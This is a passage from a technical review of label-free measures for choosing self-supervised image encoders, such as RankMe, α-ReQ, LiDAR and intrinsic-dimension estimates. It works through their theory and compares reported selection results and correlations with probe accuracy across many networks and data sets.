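Each direction with an eigenvalue well above r adds about 1/n to γ. With 20,480 examples, 2,048 such directions add an error equal to 11% of the noise variance, while 50 add 0.2%. More directions are therefore a disadvantage here, the reverse of RankMe's rule, unless they carry enough of the target to make up for the extra noise.

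This theory treats the features as given. *On the Asymptotics of Self-Supervised Pre-training* (Tinati and Tu, 2026) also accounts for errors in learning them. With many unlabelled and labelled examples, the excess error of a least-squares probe splits into two parts. The first is the error the probe would have on the ideal representation. The second comes from imperfect pre-training and shrinks as the ratio of unlabelled to labelled examples grows. The eigenvalues of the learned features do not show how much each part contributes.

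### Why no function of the spectrum is enough

The thought experiment in which Agrawal and colleagues shuffle the feature vectors among the images has a short algebraic form. Shuffling multiplies Z by a permutation matrix Π, and since ΠᵀΠ is the identity,

(ΠZ)ᵀ(ΠZ) = ZᵀZ.

Therefore, no function of the eigenvalues can detect shuffling, nor can any other measure that ignores which image each vector belongs to.

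Thilak and colleagues point out that a linear map can set the spectrum almost at will. If C = VΛVᵀ has no zero eigenvalues and M is a diagonal matrix with the eigenvalues one would like, the centred features

ZVΛ^(−1/2)M^(1/2)

have covariance M. Applied to raw pixels with no constant directions, this can produce a perfectly flat spectrum and the highest possible RankMe without recognising anything in the images. Applied to an excellent representation, it can produce a spectrum that looks collapsed, and a probe without a penalty would still make the same predictions as before. Shuffling thus changes accuracy without changing the spectrum, and a linear map can change the spectrum without changing accuracy.

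RankMe is also close to its maximum if each of many images gets its own vector of independent random numbers.

These examples show that a spectrum cannot guarantee accuracy, but the two may still be correlated. Self-supervised networks do not shuffle their outputs, because the loss favors similar outputs for different views of the same image. Among runs of one method, the networks with low-rank representations may well be the ones that have lost useful information.

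Garrido and colleagues describe their condition as necessary but not sufficient, as do Agrawal and colleagues. Strictly, the only necessary condition is on exact rank, which must be at least C − 1 for a perfect squared-error fit to C classes. A high RankMe or an α near 1 is not necessary, because a linear map can lower RankMe or move α away from 1 without changing what an unpenalised probe can fit.

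A spectral measure is easier to defend as a way to weed out poor networks, though this use does not rank the rest. Most probes are trained with a penalty or for a limited time, so they cannot use information in directions with very little variance. A badly collapsed spectrum therefore suggests that a network will do poorly on any task that needs more than a few directions. The selection procedure of Agrawal and colleagues works partly in this way. It keeps the networks whose α falls within a certain range, trains probes on them and uses the resulting accuracies to narrow the range. That still requires labels, whereas RankMe's procedure picks the network with the highest RankMe value without using any, so it depends on rank and accuracy rising together in practice.

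### Which spectrum is best for which tasks

RankMe is highest for a flat spectrum, α-ReQ favours a spectrum that decays as 1/i, and the theory of task alignment favours variance concentrated in the directions that the task uses. The theorems behind RankMe do not require flatness, since any spectrum without zeros has full rank. The main argument for a flat spectrum comes from *LeJEPA* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2025), which proposes a training method that pushes embeddings towards an isotropic Gaussian distribution, one with equal variance in all directions.

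They first compare linear probes on two sets of features with the same total variance, one with equal eigenvalues and one with unequal. For a probe with a penalty, they prove that the unequal features always give more biased weights on at least one task. The proof uses a task whose target lies along the weakest direction. In the example with eigenvalues 1 and 0.01 and a ridge penalty of 0.1, the probe's weight for that target is 91% too small, compared with 17% if both eigenvalues were 0.505. But if the target lies along the strong direction, the unequal features do better, with a bias of 9% against 17%.

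Balestriero and LeCun prove that, for a probe without a penalty, unequal eigenvalues increase the variance of the weights. In the example, the weights' total variance is about 25 times higher. This need not make the predictions worse, however. With N examples, the weight along direction i has variance σ²/(Nλᵢ), and it adds λᵢ times that amount, or σ²/N, to the variance of the predictions. The eigenvalue cancels, so K directions add σ²K/N whatever the spectrum.

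Their theorem for nearest-neighbour probes concerns an average over tasks rather than a single bad task. It assumes that the target's gradient is isotropic, meaning that on average the answer changes equally fast in every direction of feature space. Under this assumption, the isotropic Gaussian minimises the leading part of the bias for a given total variance. The Gaussian is isotropic because the theorem assumes no preferred direction in the gradient. *MM-LeJEPA* (2026) extends the method to paired data, such as two kinds of input. It replaces the isotropic assumption with one that couples the two kinds, and obtains a different target distribution.

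Das and Chaudhari (2026), in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, object that the argument for linear probes holds only in the worst case over all tasks, whereas natural tasks have structure that uneven features can exploit. One example is planning, which *Anisotropic Representations Improve Planning in JEPA World Models* (2026) studies in systems that measure the distance between the features of their actions' predicted outcome and those of a goal. The variance of each feature affects how much an error in it counts, so the method learns a separate variance for each coordinate instead of fixing them all at 1.

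The argument for a 1/i spectrum depends more on the probe than on the tasks. It requires noisy labels, a perfect minimum-norm fit and infinitely many features. Even then, the 1/i decay needs a logarithmic correction. To show which tasks would suit a 1/i spectrum, the table applies the formula for the unlearned share to three spectra with 100 directions, a total variance of 100 and an effective ridge of 1, ignoring noise and the common factor. In the concentrated spectrum, the first ten eigenvalues are each 9.1 and the others are each 0.1.

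| Where the target's variance lies | Flat | 1/i | Concentrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly on the first 10 directions | 25% | 5% | 1% |
| On all 100, falling as 1/i | 25% | 19% | 37% |
| Evenly on all 100 | 25% | 46% | 74% |
| On the last direction only | 25% | 70% | 83% |

Each of the three spectra does best on some kind of task. The flat spectrum has the same error on every task, so it is the safest choice for someone who knows nothing about the tasks. The 1/i spectrum does best of the three when the target's variance also falls as 1/i, although a somewhat flatter spectrum would do even better, leaving 15% unlearned. The concentrated spectrum has by far the lowest error if the guess about the tasks is right and the highest if it is wrong.

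Jenkinson Alvarez (2026), in *Beyond Isotropy in JEPAs*, proves a general version of this conflict. A matrix H describes which tasks are possible, and the best covariance matrix is proportional to its inverse. A flat spectrum is best only if H is the same in every direction. For any covariance shape fixed in advance, there are choices of H for which that shape is worse than the best one by a factor arbitrarily close to d, the number of dimensions. The theorem compares covariances by the largest variance that the output of a possible task can have, not by prediction error, so it does not show how much a wrong choice would reduce accuracy.

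The two-direction example roughly shows how confident one must be about future tasks to prefer an uneven spectrum. With both eigenvalues at 0.505 and the effective ridge still at 0.1, the unlearned share is 2.7% for a target on either direction. With the uneven features, it is 0.8% for a target on the strong direction and 83% for one on the weak direction. The uneven features therefore have the lower average error only if more than about 97.7% of future tasks lie on the strong direction.

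## Choosing among runs of one training method

Self-supervised training has many settings that theory does not fix, such as the learning rate, the weight decay (a constant pull on the weights towards zero) and the relative weights of the loss terms. Researchers usually run a sweep, training one network for each of several values of a setting, and keep the network with the highest probe accuracy. Agrawal and colleagues designed α-ReQ (2022), and Garrido and colleagues designed RankMe (2023), to make this choice with fewer labels or none. Their experiments provided the original evidence that a spectrum can predict accuracy.

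### α across layers and in Barlow Twins sweeps

Agrawal and colleagues began with six convolutional networks and three vision transformers that others had trained with labels on ImageNet. They took features from several depths in each network and trained linear probes on STL10 and on MIT67, a set of indoor-scene photographs. Most intermediate layers had an α below 1 in the convolutional networks and above 1 in the transformers. The deepest layers of both had an α close to 1 and the highest probe accuracy.

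On STL10, the correlation between α and accuracy was −0.922 for layers with α above 1, and the paper reports the same coefficient for layers with α below 1. If accuracy rises as α increases towards 1, the second coefficient should be positive, so either the minus sign is a misprint or the correlation is with the distance from 1.

These correlations are of little help in choosing among runs. All nine networks had learned to recognise objects, so deeper layers were bound to do better on a similar task, and any measure that changes steadily with depth will correlate with accuracy. Someone choosing among runs compares the same layer of each network, so depth is constant and can't help predict which run is more accurate.

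The sweeps with Barlow Twins are a better test. Agrawal and colleagues trained ResNet-50 encoders on CIFAR-10 and STL10 while varying the learning rate, the number of projector outputs and the weight of the decorrelation term. They chose Barlow Twins to cover a wide range of spectra, since a large enough weight on that term pushes α towards 0. After equal numbers of training steps, α tracked test accuracy over most of the range, while the training loss did not separate good networks from bad ones. They report the same relation for SimCLR.

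The loss was a weak competitor in two of the three sweeps, however. The Barlow Twins loss is

Σ (1 − Cᵢᵢ)² + λ Σ Cᵢⱼ²,

where C is the correlation matrix between the two views and the second sum runs over all pairs of different coordinates. Changing λ rescales part of the loss, and going from 128 to 1,024 outputs multiplies the number of terms in the second sum by 64. Losses from such runs are not comparable in the first place. Only the learning-rate sweep compares the loss and α on equal terms.

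The selection procedure of Agrawal and colleagues works in rounds:

1. Train a batch of networks with different settings and compute α for each.
2. Drop the networks whose α lies outside the current range, which starts out wide.
3. Train linear probes on the remaining networks.
4. Use the probe accuracies to narrow the range, keep the few best networks and start the next round.

The only work this procedure avoids is probing the networks it drops in step 2. Those networks must still be trained, because α can be measured only on a trained network.

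The printed rule for step 4 also needs correcting. Suppose five runs have α values of 0.4, 0.7, 1.0, 1.3 and 1.6 and accuracies of 60%, 66%, 70%, 68% and 61%. A sensible next range would be 0.7 to 1.3, the values on either side of the best run. On the most natural reading, the rule sets the lower end to the largest α whose network is at least as accurate as every network with a smaller α, which is 1.0. It sets the upper end to the smallest α whose network is at least as accurate as every network with a larger α, which is also 1.0, so no range is left to search.

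### RankMe's selection rule and its record

RankMe's rule is to keep the run whose embeddings have the highest RankMe value, which requires no probes. If several neighbouring values of a setting tie for the maximum, Garrido and colleagues take one at the edge of the plateau.

They tested the rule on 110 networks trained with five methods: SimCLR, VICReg, two variants of VICReg, and DINO. Every network had a ResNet-50 encoder and was trained on ImageNet for 100 epochs (passes through the data). They then used linear probes to measure accuracy on ImageNet and ten other data sets, including satellite photographs and rendered scenes in which the task is to count objects. Within each method, accuracy generally rose with RankMe, most clearly for DINO. Every network scored between 95% and 97% on the satellite images, which left almost no difference in accuracy to predict.

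The next table gives the ImageNet accuracy, measured on the representation, of the network each rule picked. The column for the average run gives the mean of the individual runs' accuracies, which is the accuracy to expect from picking a run at random.

| Sweep | Average run | α-ReQ | RankMe | ImageNet labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VICReg, covariance weight | 66.7 | 67.9 | 67.8 | 68.2 |
| VICReg, invariance weight | 67.1 | 67.5 | 67.9 | 68.2 |
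| VICReg, learning rate | 65.1 | 59.5 | 68.2 | 68.6 |
| VICReg, weight decay | 60.4 | 67.8 | 67.8 | 68.0 |
| SimCLR, temperature | 65.8 | 63.5 | 67.1 | 68.5 |
| SimCLR, learning rate | 67.9 | 68.1 | 68.0 | 68.5 |
| SimCLR, weight decay | 57.1 | 32.3 | 68.3 | 68.3 |
| DINO, teacher temperature | 71.6 | 71.7 | 72.2 | 72.3 |
| DINO, student temperature | 68.0 | 66.2 | 72.4 | 72.4 |

(The temperature is the scaling inside the loss that makes a network's choices sharper or softer.)

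The runs RankMe chooses score on average 0.4 points below those chosen using labels and 3.3 points above the average run. The largest gap to the label-based choice is 1.4 points, for the SimCLR temperature. In the SimCLR learning-rate sweep, RankMe does no better than chance, but a better choice would have gained little.

α-ReQ did worse than the average run in four of the nine sweeps. Its choice of a network with 32.3% accuracy is less damning than it looks, because the same network scored 38.7% on iNaturalist, against 38.9% for the network with the best ImageNet accuracy, and 68.5% against 69.2% on SUN397, a set of scenes. As the weight decay rose in this sweep, ImageNet accuracy fell from 68% to 32% while accuracy on the other data sets hardly moved. That suggests a problem with the ImageNet probe rather than the encoder. Without this sweep, α-ReQ's choices average 66.5%, practically the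 same as the average run's 66.6%.

When Garrido and colleagues measured accuracy on the embeddings instead, α-ReQ did worst in the VICReg learning-rate sweep, where the network it picked reached 36.2%, against 59.7% for the label-based choice. RankMe picked the best network in that sweep. RankMe's largest miss on embeddings was for the DINO teacher temperature, where its choice and α-ReQ's both reached 53.3%, against 54.6% for the label-based choice. α-ReQ is at a disadvantage on embeddings because collapsed embeddings do not follow a power law. The comparison is also stricter than what α-ReQ's inventors proposed, because they would have used some probes to find a good range for α.

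On Food101, a set of food photographs and one of the eleven data sets, every network in the tables of Garrido and colleagues scored between 74.99% and 75.01%. These scores are very unlikely to be correct, since Thilak and colleagues report accuracies from 56% to 79% for their own networks on the same data set. Averages over all eleven data sets therefore slightly understate the differences between selection rules.

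A more serious concern is that some settings act on the spectrum directly. A larger covariance weight in VICReg decorrelates the embedding's coordinates more strongly and so tends to raise RankMe, whether or not the features improve. In that sweep, the network with the largest of the twelve weights, 16, had the highest RankMe. Selecting it lost only 0.4 points on ImageNet, but on StanfordCars it scored 51.1%, against 55.7% for the network selected using labels and 58.9% for the network with a weight of 1. In a wider sweep, an even larger weight might well have had the highest RankMe.

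### Other probes, other training data and the limit to one method

Garrido and colleagues found a similar relation between RankMe and accuracy when they replaced the linear classifier with a small three-layer network on SUN397 and with a nearest-neighbour probe on ImageNet.

They also trained networks on iNaturalist, where ImageNet labels might not be a good guide. In the sweep of VICReg's covariance weight, choosing by RankMe gave 36.9% accuracy on iNaturalist, and the best network reached 37.0%. Choosing by ImageNet accuracy gave 35.6%, and choosing by α-ReQ gave 25.4%. In the SimCLR temperature sweep, however, choosing by ImageNet accuracy gave the best network, at 28.6%, while choosing by RankMe gave 27.1%.

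Fine-tuning changes the encoder's weights, so the theory gives no reason to expect the rank before fine-tuning to matter. RankMe still did reasonably well. For object detection, its choices matched or beat those made by ImageNet probe accuracy. When SimCLR was fine-tuned with labels for only 1% of ImageNet, the temperature chosen by RankMe gave 30.9% and the one chosen by the accuracy of a probe with all the labels gave 31.3%, both well below the 34.6% from the best temperature.

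For DINO, RankMe can be computed without processing any images. Garrido and colleagues applied it to the weights of the projector's last layer, which holds prototypes (vectors that serve as cluster centres). This method selected the best network in both temperature sweeps.

Garrido and colleagues restrict RankMe to comparing runs of the same method, because accuracy depends on more than rank. In their results, SimCLR's embeddings have a much lower rank than VICReg's, yet the best reported runs of the two methods reach 68.5% and 68.6% accuracy.

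Even within one method, varying a single setting makes a selection rule look better than it is. Thilak and colleagues point out that the other settings usually have values that earlier researchers tuned using labels. On a new kind of data, where nobody has tuned anything, several settings may be wrong at once. Thilak and colleagues therefore added random searches, which vary all the settings together.

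### Adding the training loss

The training loss mostly measures whether the views of an image agree, which RankMe does not measure. Either quantity can be misleading on its own, since a collapsed network can have a low loss and random outputs can have a high rank.

In *Understanding Collapse in Non-Contrastive Siamese Representation Learning*, Li, Efros and Pathak (2022) studied SimSiam, which makes one view's embedding predict the other's and has no explicit term against collapse. For each of 22 networks, they recorded the loss on ImageNet's validation images and measured collapse by the area under the explained-variance curve. This curve plots the share of total variance in the first k directions against k. The area is about one half for a flat spectrum, where the curve is a straight line, and close to 1 when the features lie along a single line.

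A linear formula combining the loss and the degree of collapse predicted probe accuracy well, but neither measure did so alone. A lower loss or a flatter spectrum therefore goes with a more accurate network when the other is held fixed. This helps explain why choosing by the loss alone can select the least accurate network.

The drawback is that fitting the formula's coefficients requires probe accuracies for a set of networks, so Garrido and colleagues reject the approach for fully unlabelled data. It is doubtful that coefficients from ImageNet would carry over to medical scans, for example, because the scale of the loss depends on the images and the alterations.

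### LiDAR: discounting variation among views

LiDAR, from Thilak and colleagues (2023), combines the two kinds of information without fitted coefficients. It is based on linear discriminant analysis, a classical method for finding directions in which classes differ a lot compared with the spread inside each class. LiDAR uses no labels, so it treats each image as its own class and the altered views of that image as the members of the class.

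The calculation takes n images with q views each. Write e for the embedding of a view, μₓ for the average embedding over the views of image x, and μ for the average over all images. The between-image covariance describes how the averages differ from image to image:

Σ_b = average over images of (μₓ − μ)(μₓ − μ)ᵀ.

The within-image covariance describes how the views scatter around their own image's average:

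Σ_w = average over images and views of (e − μₓ)(e − μₓ)ᵀ, plus δI.

Here I is the identity matrix, and the small constant δ makes sure that Σ_w has an inverse. The next step rescales the between-image variation by the within-image variation:

Σ_LiDAR = Σ_w^(−1/2) Σ_b Σ_w^(−1/2).

LiDAR is the effective rank of this matrix, computed from its eigenvalues. (RankMe uses singular values of the feature matrix, so the two numbers are not on the same scale.)

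Suppose an embedding has two coordinates. The first reflects what the image shows. Its average over an image's views has a variance of 4 between images, and the views scatter around that average with a variance of 1. The second coordinate reflects only the random alterations. Its average is 0 for every image, and the views scatter with a variance of 5. Over all views, each coordinate has a total variance of 5, so the ordinary covariance matrix is perfectly flat and every rank measure gives 2. LiDAR separates the two sources:

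- Σ_b has 4 and 0 on its diagonal.
- Σ_w has 1 and 5 on its diagonal, ignoring δ.
- Σ_LiDAR has 4/1 = 4 and 0/5 = 0, so LiDAR is 1.

Thilak and colleagues prove more generally that appending any number of coordinates containing independent noise does not raise LiDAR, provided that δ is small enough.

LiDAR also resists a trick that defeats RankMe, in which a linear map gives the features any spectrum one likes. If an invertible matrix A transforms every embedding, Σ_b becomes AΣ_bAᵀ and, leaving out δ, Σ_w becomes AΣ_wAᵀ. The eigenvalues of Σ_LiDAR are those of Σ_w⁻¹Σ_b, which turns into

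(AΣ_wAᵀ)⁻¹(AΣ_bAᵀ) = (Aᵀ)⁻¹(Σ_w⁻¹Σ_b)Aᵀ.

This matrix has the same eigenvalues as Σ_w⁻¹Σ_b, so LiDAR stays the same. LiDAR still does not change under a shuffle that swaps all the views of one image with all the views of another, although such a shuffle ruins accuracy. This is because LiDAR measures how many ways the network can distinguish images, which need not help it distinguish dogs from cats.

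LiDAR also increases with evenness. If two directions each have a ratio of between-image to within-image variance of 4, LiDAR is 2. If one ratio rises to 40, LiDAR drops to 1.36, even though the network now distinguishes images better.

The number of views matters because an average over q views keeps 1/q of the noise. If 100 of 2,048 directions have a ratio of 4 and the rest contain only noise, LiDAR should be 100, but with ten views per image and no correction it would be about 490. Thilak and colleagues use unbiased estimates, which avoid this error on average. They found 1,000 images with 50 views each sufficient for I-JEPA. For SimCLR and VICReg, which have longer features, they used ten views each of 5,000 and 10,000 images respectively.

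Extracting features from all these views takes time. For I-JEPA, it took 97 seconds for LiDAR and 11 for RankMe, while the matrix calculations took less than a second for either. The difference is trivial compared with the time spent on training. A bigger obstacle is that one has to know how the training program altered the images, and someone who has only downloaded an encoder may not know this.

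### RankMe and LiDAR on the same runs

Thilak and colleagues compared the two measures on five methods. One was data2vec. Like I-JEPA, it has a student network that sees a partly hidden image and predicts the features a teacher network computes from the whole image. They also tried RankMe on altered views instead of clean images. Each table cell gives Kendall's τ between the measure and ImageNet probe accuracy, followed by the accuracy of the network the measure picked. For I-JEPA, data2vec and DINO, the LiDAR column uses the student's embeddings.

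| Networks | RankMe | RankMe, altered views | LiDAR | Best network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-JEPA, grid search | 0.58, 56.8% | 0.75, 67.9% | 0.82, 67.9% | 70.6% |
| I-JEPA, random search | 0.83, 53.4% | 0.90, 53.4% | 0.84, 61.2% | 69.0% |
| data2vec | 0.22, 48.7% | 0.28, 51.5% | 0.55, 59.4% | 60.4% |
| SimCLR, random search | 0.50, 56.5% | 0.58, 57.8% | 0.82, 58.9% | 59.1% |
| DINO | 0.63, 75.4% | not given | 0.72, 75.4% | 75.5% |

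In all five rows, LiDAR has a higher correlation with accuracy than RankMe on clean images and selects a network at least as good as RankMe's. For data2vec, RankMe's τ of 0.22 means that it puts only 61% of the pairs of networks in the same order as accuracy does, compared with 78% for LiDAR and 50% for guessing. For I-JEPA's grid search, RankMe did worst when the size of the hidden target blocks varied, with a τ of 0.29 against LiDAR's 0.79.

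The rows for I-JEPA's grid search, data2vec and DINO include snapshots from different stages of the same runs, so their correlations don't purely reflect how well a measure chooses between finished runs. A late snapshot is usually more accurate than an early one, which raises the correlation for a measure that simply rises during training and lowers it for RankMe, which peaks early in some I-JEPA runs.

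In the random search for I-JEPA, RankMe on altered views had the highest correlation, 0.90, but the network it ranked first was 15.6 points below the best. A high correlation does not guarantee a good choice, because τ counts every pair equally, while selection depends only on which network comes first. If a measure orders 19 of 20 networks perfectly but ranks the worst one first, τ is still 0.80. With a small labelled set, one could guard against this by probing the top few networks.

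Someone without labels also would not know which branch's embeddings to use for LiDAR. In the random search, selecting by LiDAR on the teacher's embeddings gave a network with 66.9%, compared with 61.2% for the student's. In the grid search, the student's embeddings gave the better network, with 67.9% compared with 65.1%.

A bad choice often lost less accuracy on other data sets. In the same random search, the network with the best ImageNet accuracy averaged 74.9% over five other data sets. The network selected using RankMe averaged 73.2%, a gap of 1.6 points compared with 15.6 on ImageNet. The networks selected using student LiDAR and teacher LiDAR averaged 76.2% and 77.3%, both better than the network with the best ImageNet accuracy.

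For VICReg, Thilak and colleagues repeated the 32 settings of Garrido and colleagues and computed the measures at five points in training. Spearman's coefficient for RankMe fell from 0.61 at epoch 20 to 0.32 at epoch 100, while LiDAR's rose from 0.70 to 0.92. This is LiDAR's largest advantage in the paper. However, both measures were computed on the representation, so we can't tell from this test how RankMe would have done on the embedding, where its inventors compute it. LiDAR's advantage for choosing a network also depended on which setting varied. When only the invariance weight varied, choosing by RankMe gave an accuracy of 59.5% and choosing by LiDAR gave 62.6%, while the best network reached 62.8%. When only the learning rate varied, both measures led to the best network. When only the weight decay varied, both led to the same network, two points below the best.

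A measure that works on one layer of a network can mislead on the next. LiDAR failed on VICReg's embeddings, where its correlation with accuracy was sometimes negative, particularly when the embeddings had many dimensions. This may be because VICReg's loss pulls together the embeddings of an image's views. The within-image variance may then be so small that dividing by it mostly amplifies sampling error, or gives a result that depends on δ.

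### A newer comparison from 2026

In *IdEst*, Mordacq, Kalogeiton and Oudot (2026) tested α-ReQ, RankMe and LiDAR against a measure that does not use the spectrum. This measure estimates the representation's intrinsic dimension, which is the number of dimensions of the possibly curved surface on which the features lie. They choose the network with the lowest estimate because, in theory, a classifier needs fewer examples to cover a surface with fewer dimensions.

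The estimate relies on minimum spanning trees, which connect all the points of a sample with the shortest possible total length of straight links. On a surface of dimension d, the total length grows with the number of points n roughly as n^((d−1)/d). On a curve, extra points hardly lengthen the tree, and on a flat sheet the length grows as the square root of n. Mordacq and colleagues draw samples of increasing size, up to 50,000 images, and fit a line to the logarithm of length against the logarithm of sample size. If the slope is m, the dimension is 1/(1 − m). In high dimensions, the result is sensitive to small changes in the slope. A slope of 0.95 gives 20 dimensions, and 0.96 gives 25.

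The sweeps covered three settings for VICReg, DINO and I-JEPA, and two for a second DINO encoder. The table gives the ImageNet accuracy of the one network selected with each measure from all the runs of a method.

| Networks | Worst to best | α-ReQ | RankMe | LiDAR | IdEst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VICReg, ResNet-50 | 37.5–69.1 | 53.5 | 69.1 | 65.0 | 65.5 |
| DINO, ResNet-50 | 57.9–68.4 | 63.0 | 67.3 | 67.3 | 67.6 |
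| DINO, vision transformer | 48.4–69.1 | 58.6 | 63.6 | 65.5 | 65.5 |
| I-JEPA, vision transformer | 49.0–66.5 | 49.0 | 61.9 | 63.4 | 66.4 |

The networks picked by α-ReQ fall short of the best by 12.3 points on average, compared with 3.0 for LiDAR, 2.8 for RankMe and 2.0 for IdEst. These averages cover only four groups of networks, so the order of LiDAR, RankMe and IdEst could easily change. But α-ReQ also did poorly in the earlier tests, and for I-JEPA it picked the worst network available.

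RankMe's average gap here is several times the 0.4 points in the 2023 table, perhaps partly because Mordacq and colleagues define RankMe on the representation rather than the embedding. RankMe was also erratic in the nine single-setting sweeps for VICReg, the DINO transformer and I-JEPA, picking the best network in four and the worst in another four. It picked the worst in the learning-rate sweeps for both DINO and I-JEPA. LiDAR never picked the worst network in these nine sweeps, which may matter more to a cautious user than the average gap.

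Mordacq and colleagues also probed the chosen networks from the VICReg, DINO transformer and I-JEPA groups on five other data sets, including birds, aircraft and indoor and outdoor scenes. Averaged over the three groups, accuracy was 62.1% for RankMe's choices, 62.4% for LiDAR's and 62.5% for IdEst's. Choosing by ImageNet accuracy gave 62.8%, so using a million ImageNet labels to choose a network improved average accuracy on these other data sets by less than a point. Results varied by group, however. LiDAR's choice scored 3.7 points above the label-based choice for VICReg and 3.1 points below it for DINO.

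## Comparing models of different kinds

Most people who need image features download a pretrained network instead of training one. The available networks differ in architecture, width, training method and training data, and many were trained with labels. Ranking them by a spectral measure would save a lot of probing. Garrido and colleagues limited RankMe to comparing runs of one method, but others have tested how well spectral measures work across different kinds of models.

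Tsitsulin and colleagues were the first to compare these measures together, checking each against ImageNet accuracy across networks from a public library of models trained with labels. In a test of about fifty selected networks on the ImageNet training images, α-ReQ, NESum (the stable rank of centred features) and the condition number all correlated significantly with accuracy. In a test of over 1,000 networks on the smaller validation set, most correlations fell to nearly zero, and only those for NESum, stable rank and Self-Cluster stayed significant. RankMe did not predict accuracy in either test, with or without division by the feature dimension. These networks had already learned ImageNet's classes from labels, so the result may not carry over to self-supervised encoders or to other tasks.

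### 260 networks on six data sets

Arputharaj and colleagues tested 260 vision networks: 209 trained with labels, 32 self-supervised, and 19 trained first without labels and then with them. Most are vision transformers or one of three kinds of convolutional network (ResNet, RegNet and ConvNeXt). The six main data sets are CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes), ImageNet, Food-101, Flowers-102, Places-365 (scenes) and EuroSAT (satellite images of land use). The ImageNet results call for some caution because most of the networks were trained on ImageNet.

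They measured accuracy with two probes. The first is a linear probe whose weights come from a formula instead of gradual training:

W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀY,

where X holds the feature vectors scaled to length 1, Y marks the correct class of each image and λ is a small penalty of 0.001. The second is a nearest-neighbour probe that uses a single neighbour.

Many of the 260 networks are closely related, such as one design trained at two image sizes, so an ordinary significance test would count the same evidence several times. Arputharaj and colleagues therefore grouped networks that share a base architecture, width and type of training, and estimated uncertainty by resampling whole groups 1,000 times. They also corrected for testing many correlations.

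The table gives the Spearman correlation between each measure and least-squares probe accuracy across all the networks. An asterisk marks a significant result. For Self-Cluster and intrinsic dimension, lower values should be better, so a negative coefficient counts as success.

| Measure | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet | Food-101 | Flowers-102 | Places-365 | EuroSAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RankMe | 0.24* | 0.22* | 0.38* | 0.09 | 0.46* | 0.42* |
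| RankMe divided by d | −0.14 | −0.05 | −0.10 | −0.20 | 0.01 | −0.55* |
| NESum | 0.23* | 0.10 | 0.41* | 0.41* | 0.30* | −0.26* |
| Condition number | 0.33* | 0.16 | 0.27* | 0.15 | 0.37* | 0.55* |
| Self-Cluster | −0.18 | −0.09 | −0.30* | −0.26* | −0.27* | 0.09 |
| Intrinsic dimension | −0.60* | −0.63* | −0.37* | −0.76* | −0.18* | −0.21* |

RankMe does better than chance on five data sets, but not by enough to be useful for choosing a network. For roughly bell-shaped data, a correlation coefficient of 0.46 means RankMe ranks about 66% of pairs of networks correctly, and 0.09 means 53%. The comparison also puts RankMe at a disadvantage, because Arputharaj and colleagues computed it on representations instead of the embeddings it was designed for.

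α-ReQ did worse. Its hypothesis is that accuracy peaks at an exponent of 1, so among networks with exponents below 1, accuracy should rise with α. It fell significantly on all three data sets that had enough such networks to give a significant result: the coefficients were −0.54 on CIFAR-100, −0.35 on ImageNet and −0.32 on Places-365. The distance from 1 gives the same picture. On ImageNet, Flowers-102 and EuroSAT, networks further from 1 were significantly more accurate, and on the other three data sets the distance made no significant difference. The choice of fitting range affects these numbers, but for EuroSAT the result held with all five ranges that Arputharaj and colleagues tried.

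### Width as a confounder

RankMe correlates far better with accuracy when the comparison stays within one architecture. Across four architectures and six data sets, the correlation is significant in 23 of the 24 combinations, with coefficients from 0.36 to 0.94. The exception is vision transformers on ImageNet. Arputharaj and colleagues conclude that one should not rank networks from different architectures together.

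Dividing RankMe by the feature dimension leaves only one of the 24 correlations significantly positive and makes eight significantly negative. For RegNets on Flowers-102, the coefficient falls from 0.70 to −0.82.

Width could explain both results. If every network in a family had a RankMe equal to 70% of its number of features, RankMe would rank the networks by width, and RankMe divided by width would be the same for all of them. The larger networks in a family are usually wider as well as deeper, and they tend to be more accurate. RankMe would therefore correlate with accuracy even if it measured only width.

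The same explanation accounts for the weaker correlations across all architectures, because width is a poor guide to size when architectures differ. The ResNet-50 from VICReg has 2,048 features and 23.5 million parameters, while a base-sized vision transformer has 768 features and about 86 million parameters. Mordacq and colleagues found a similar problem among released self-supervised models. The largest DINOv3 network, with 7 billion parameters, was a clear outlier in RankMe compared with a much smaller DINOv3 network that had similar ImageNet accuracy.

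Comparing networks of similar width is a more direct check. In an appendix, Arputharaj and colleagues sort the networks into four bands by number of features: up to 520, 521 to 960, 961 to 1,792, and above 1,792. With six data sets, this again gives 24 combinations. For each measure, the next table counts the significant correlations in the predicted direction, with those in the opposite direction in brackets.

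| Measure | Within one architecture | Within one band of widths |
|---|---|---|
| RankMe | 23 (0) | 3 (2) |
| RankMe divided by d | 1 (8) | 1 (4) |
| NESum | 15 (1) | 4 (4) |
| Intrinsic dimension | 16 (0) | 16 (1) |

RankMe's three successes are all in the top band. That band has no upper limit and includes networks with 2,048 and 4,096 features, so differences in width may still affect the results there. Smaller groups make significance harder to reach, but intrinsic dimension still has all 16 of its successes, so group size is not the main reason for RankMe's drop. Many of RankMe's coefficients within bands are also close to zero. In the band from 521 to 960 features, for example, they are −0.03 on CIFAR-100, −0.00 on ImageNet and −0.07 on Places-365.

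The claim that width drives RankMe's success is an inference from these tables. Arputharaj and colleagues name architecture as the confounder, and they did not compute RankMe's correlation with accuracy while holding width exactly constant. Dividing by d also biases the comparison, because it penalises width itself. Wide networks may be more accurate because they have more directions to use. RankMe would then measure something that matters, but a user who already knows the width would still learn little from it.

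### Self-supervised networks and networks trained with labels

The type of training changes the results as much as the architecture does. The next table shows the coefficients for the 32 self-supervised networks alone.

| Measure | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet | Food-101 | Flowers-102 | Places-365 | EuroSAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RankMe | 0.23 | 0.33 | 0.15 | −0.18 | 0.41* | 0.62* |
| RankMe divided by d | 0.61* | 0.50* | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.56* | −0.00 |
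| NESum | 0.66* | 0.43* | 0.75* | 0.89* | 0.52* | 0.37* |
| Self-Cluster | −0.81* | −0.73* | −0.91* | −0.89* | −0.63* | −0.25 |
| Intrinsic dimension | −0.69* | −0.46* | −0.73* | −0.88* | −0.52* | 0.28 |

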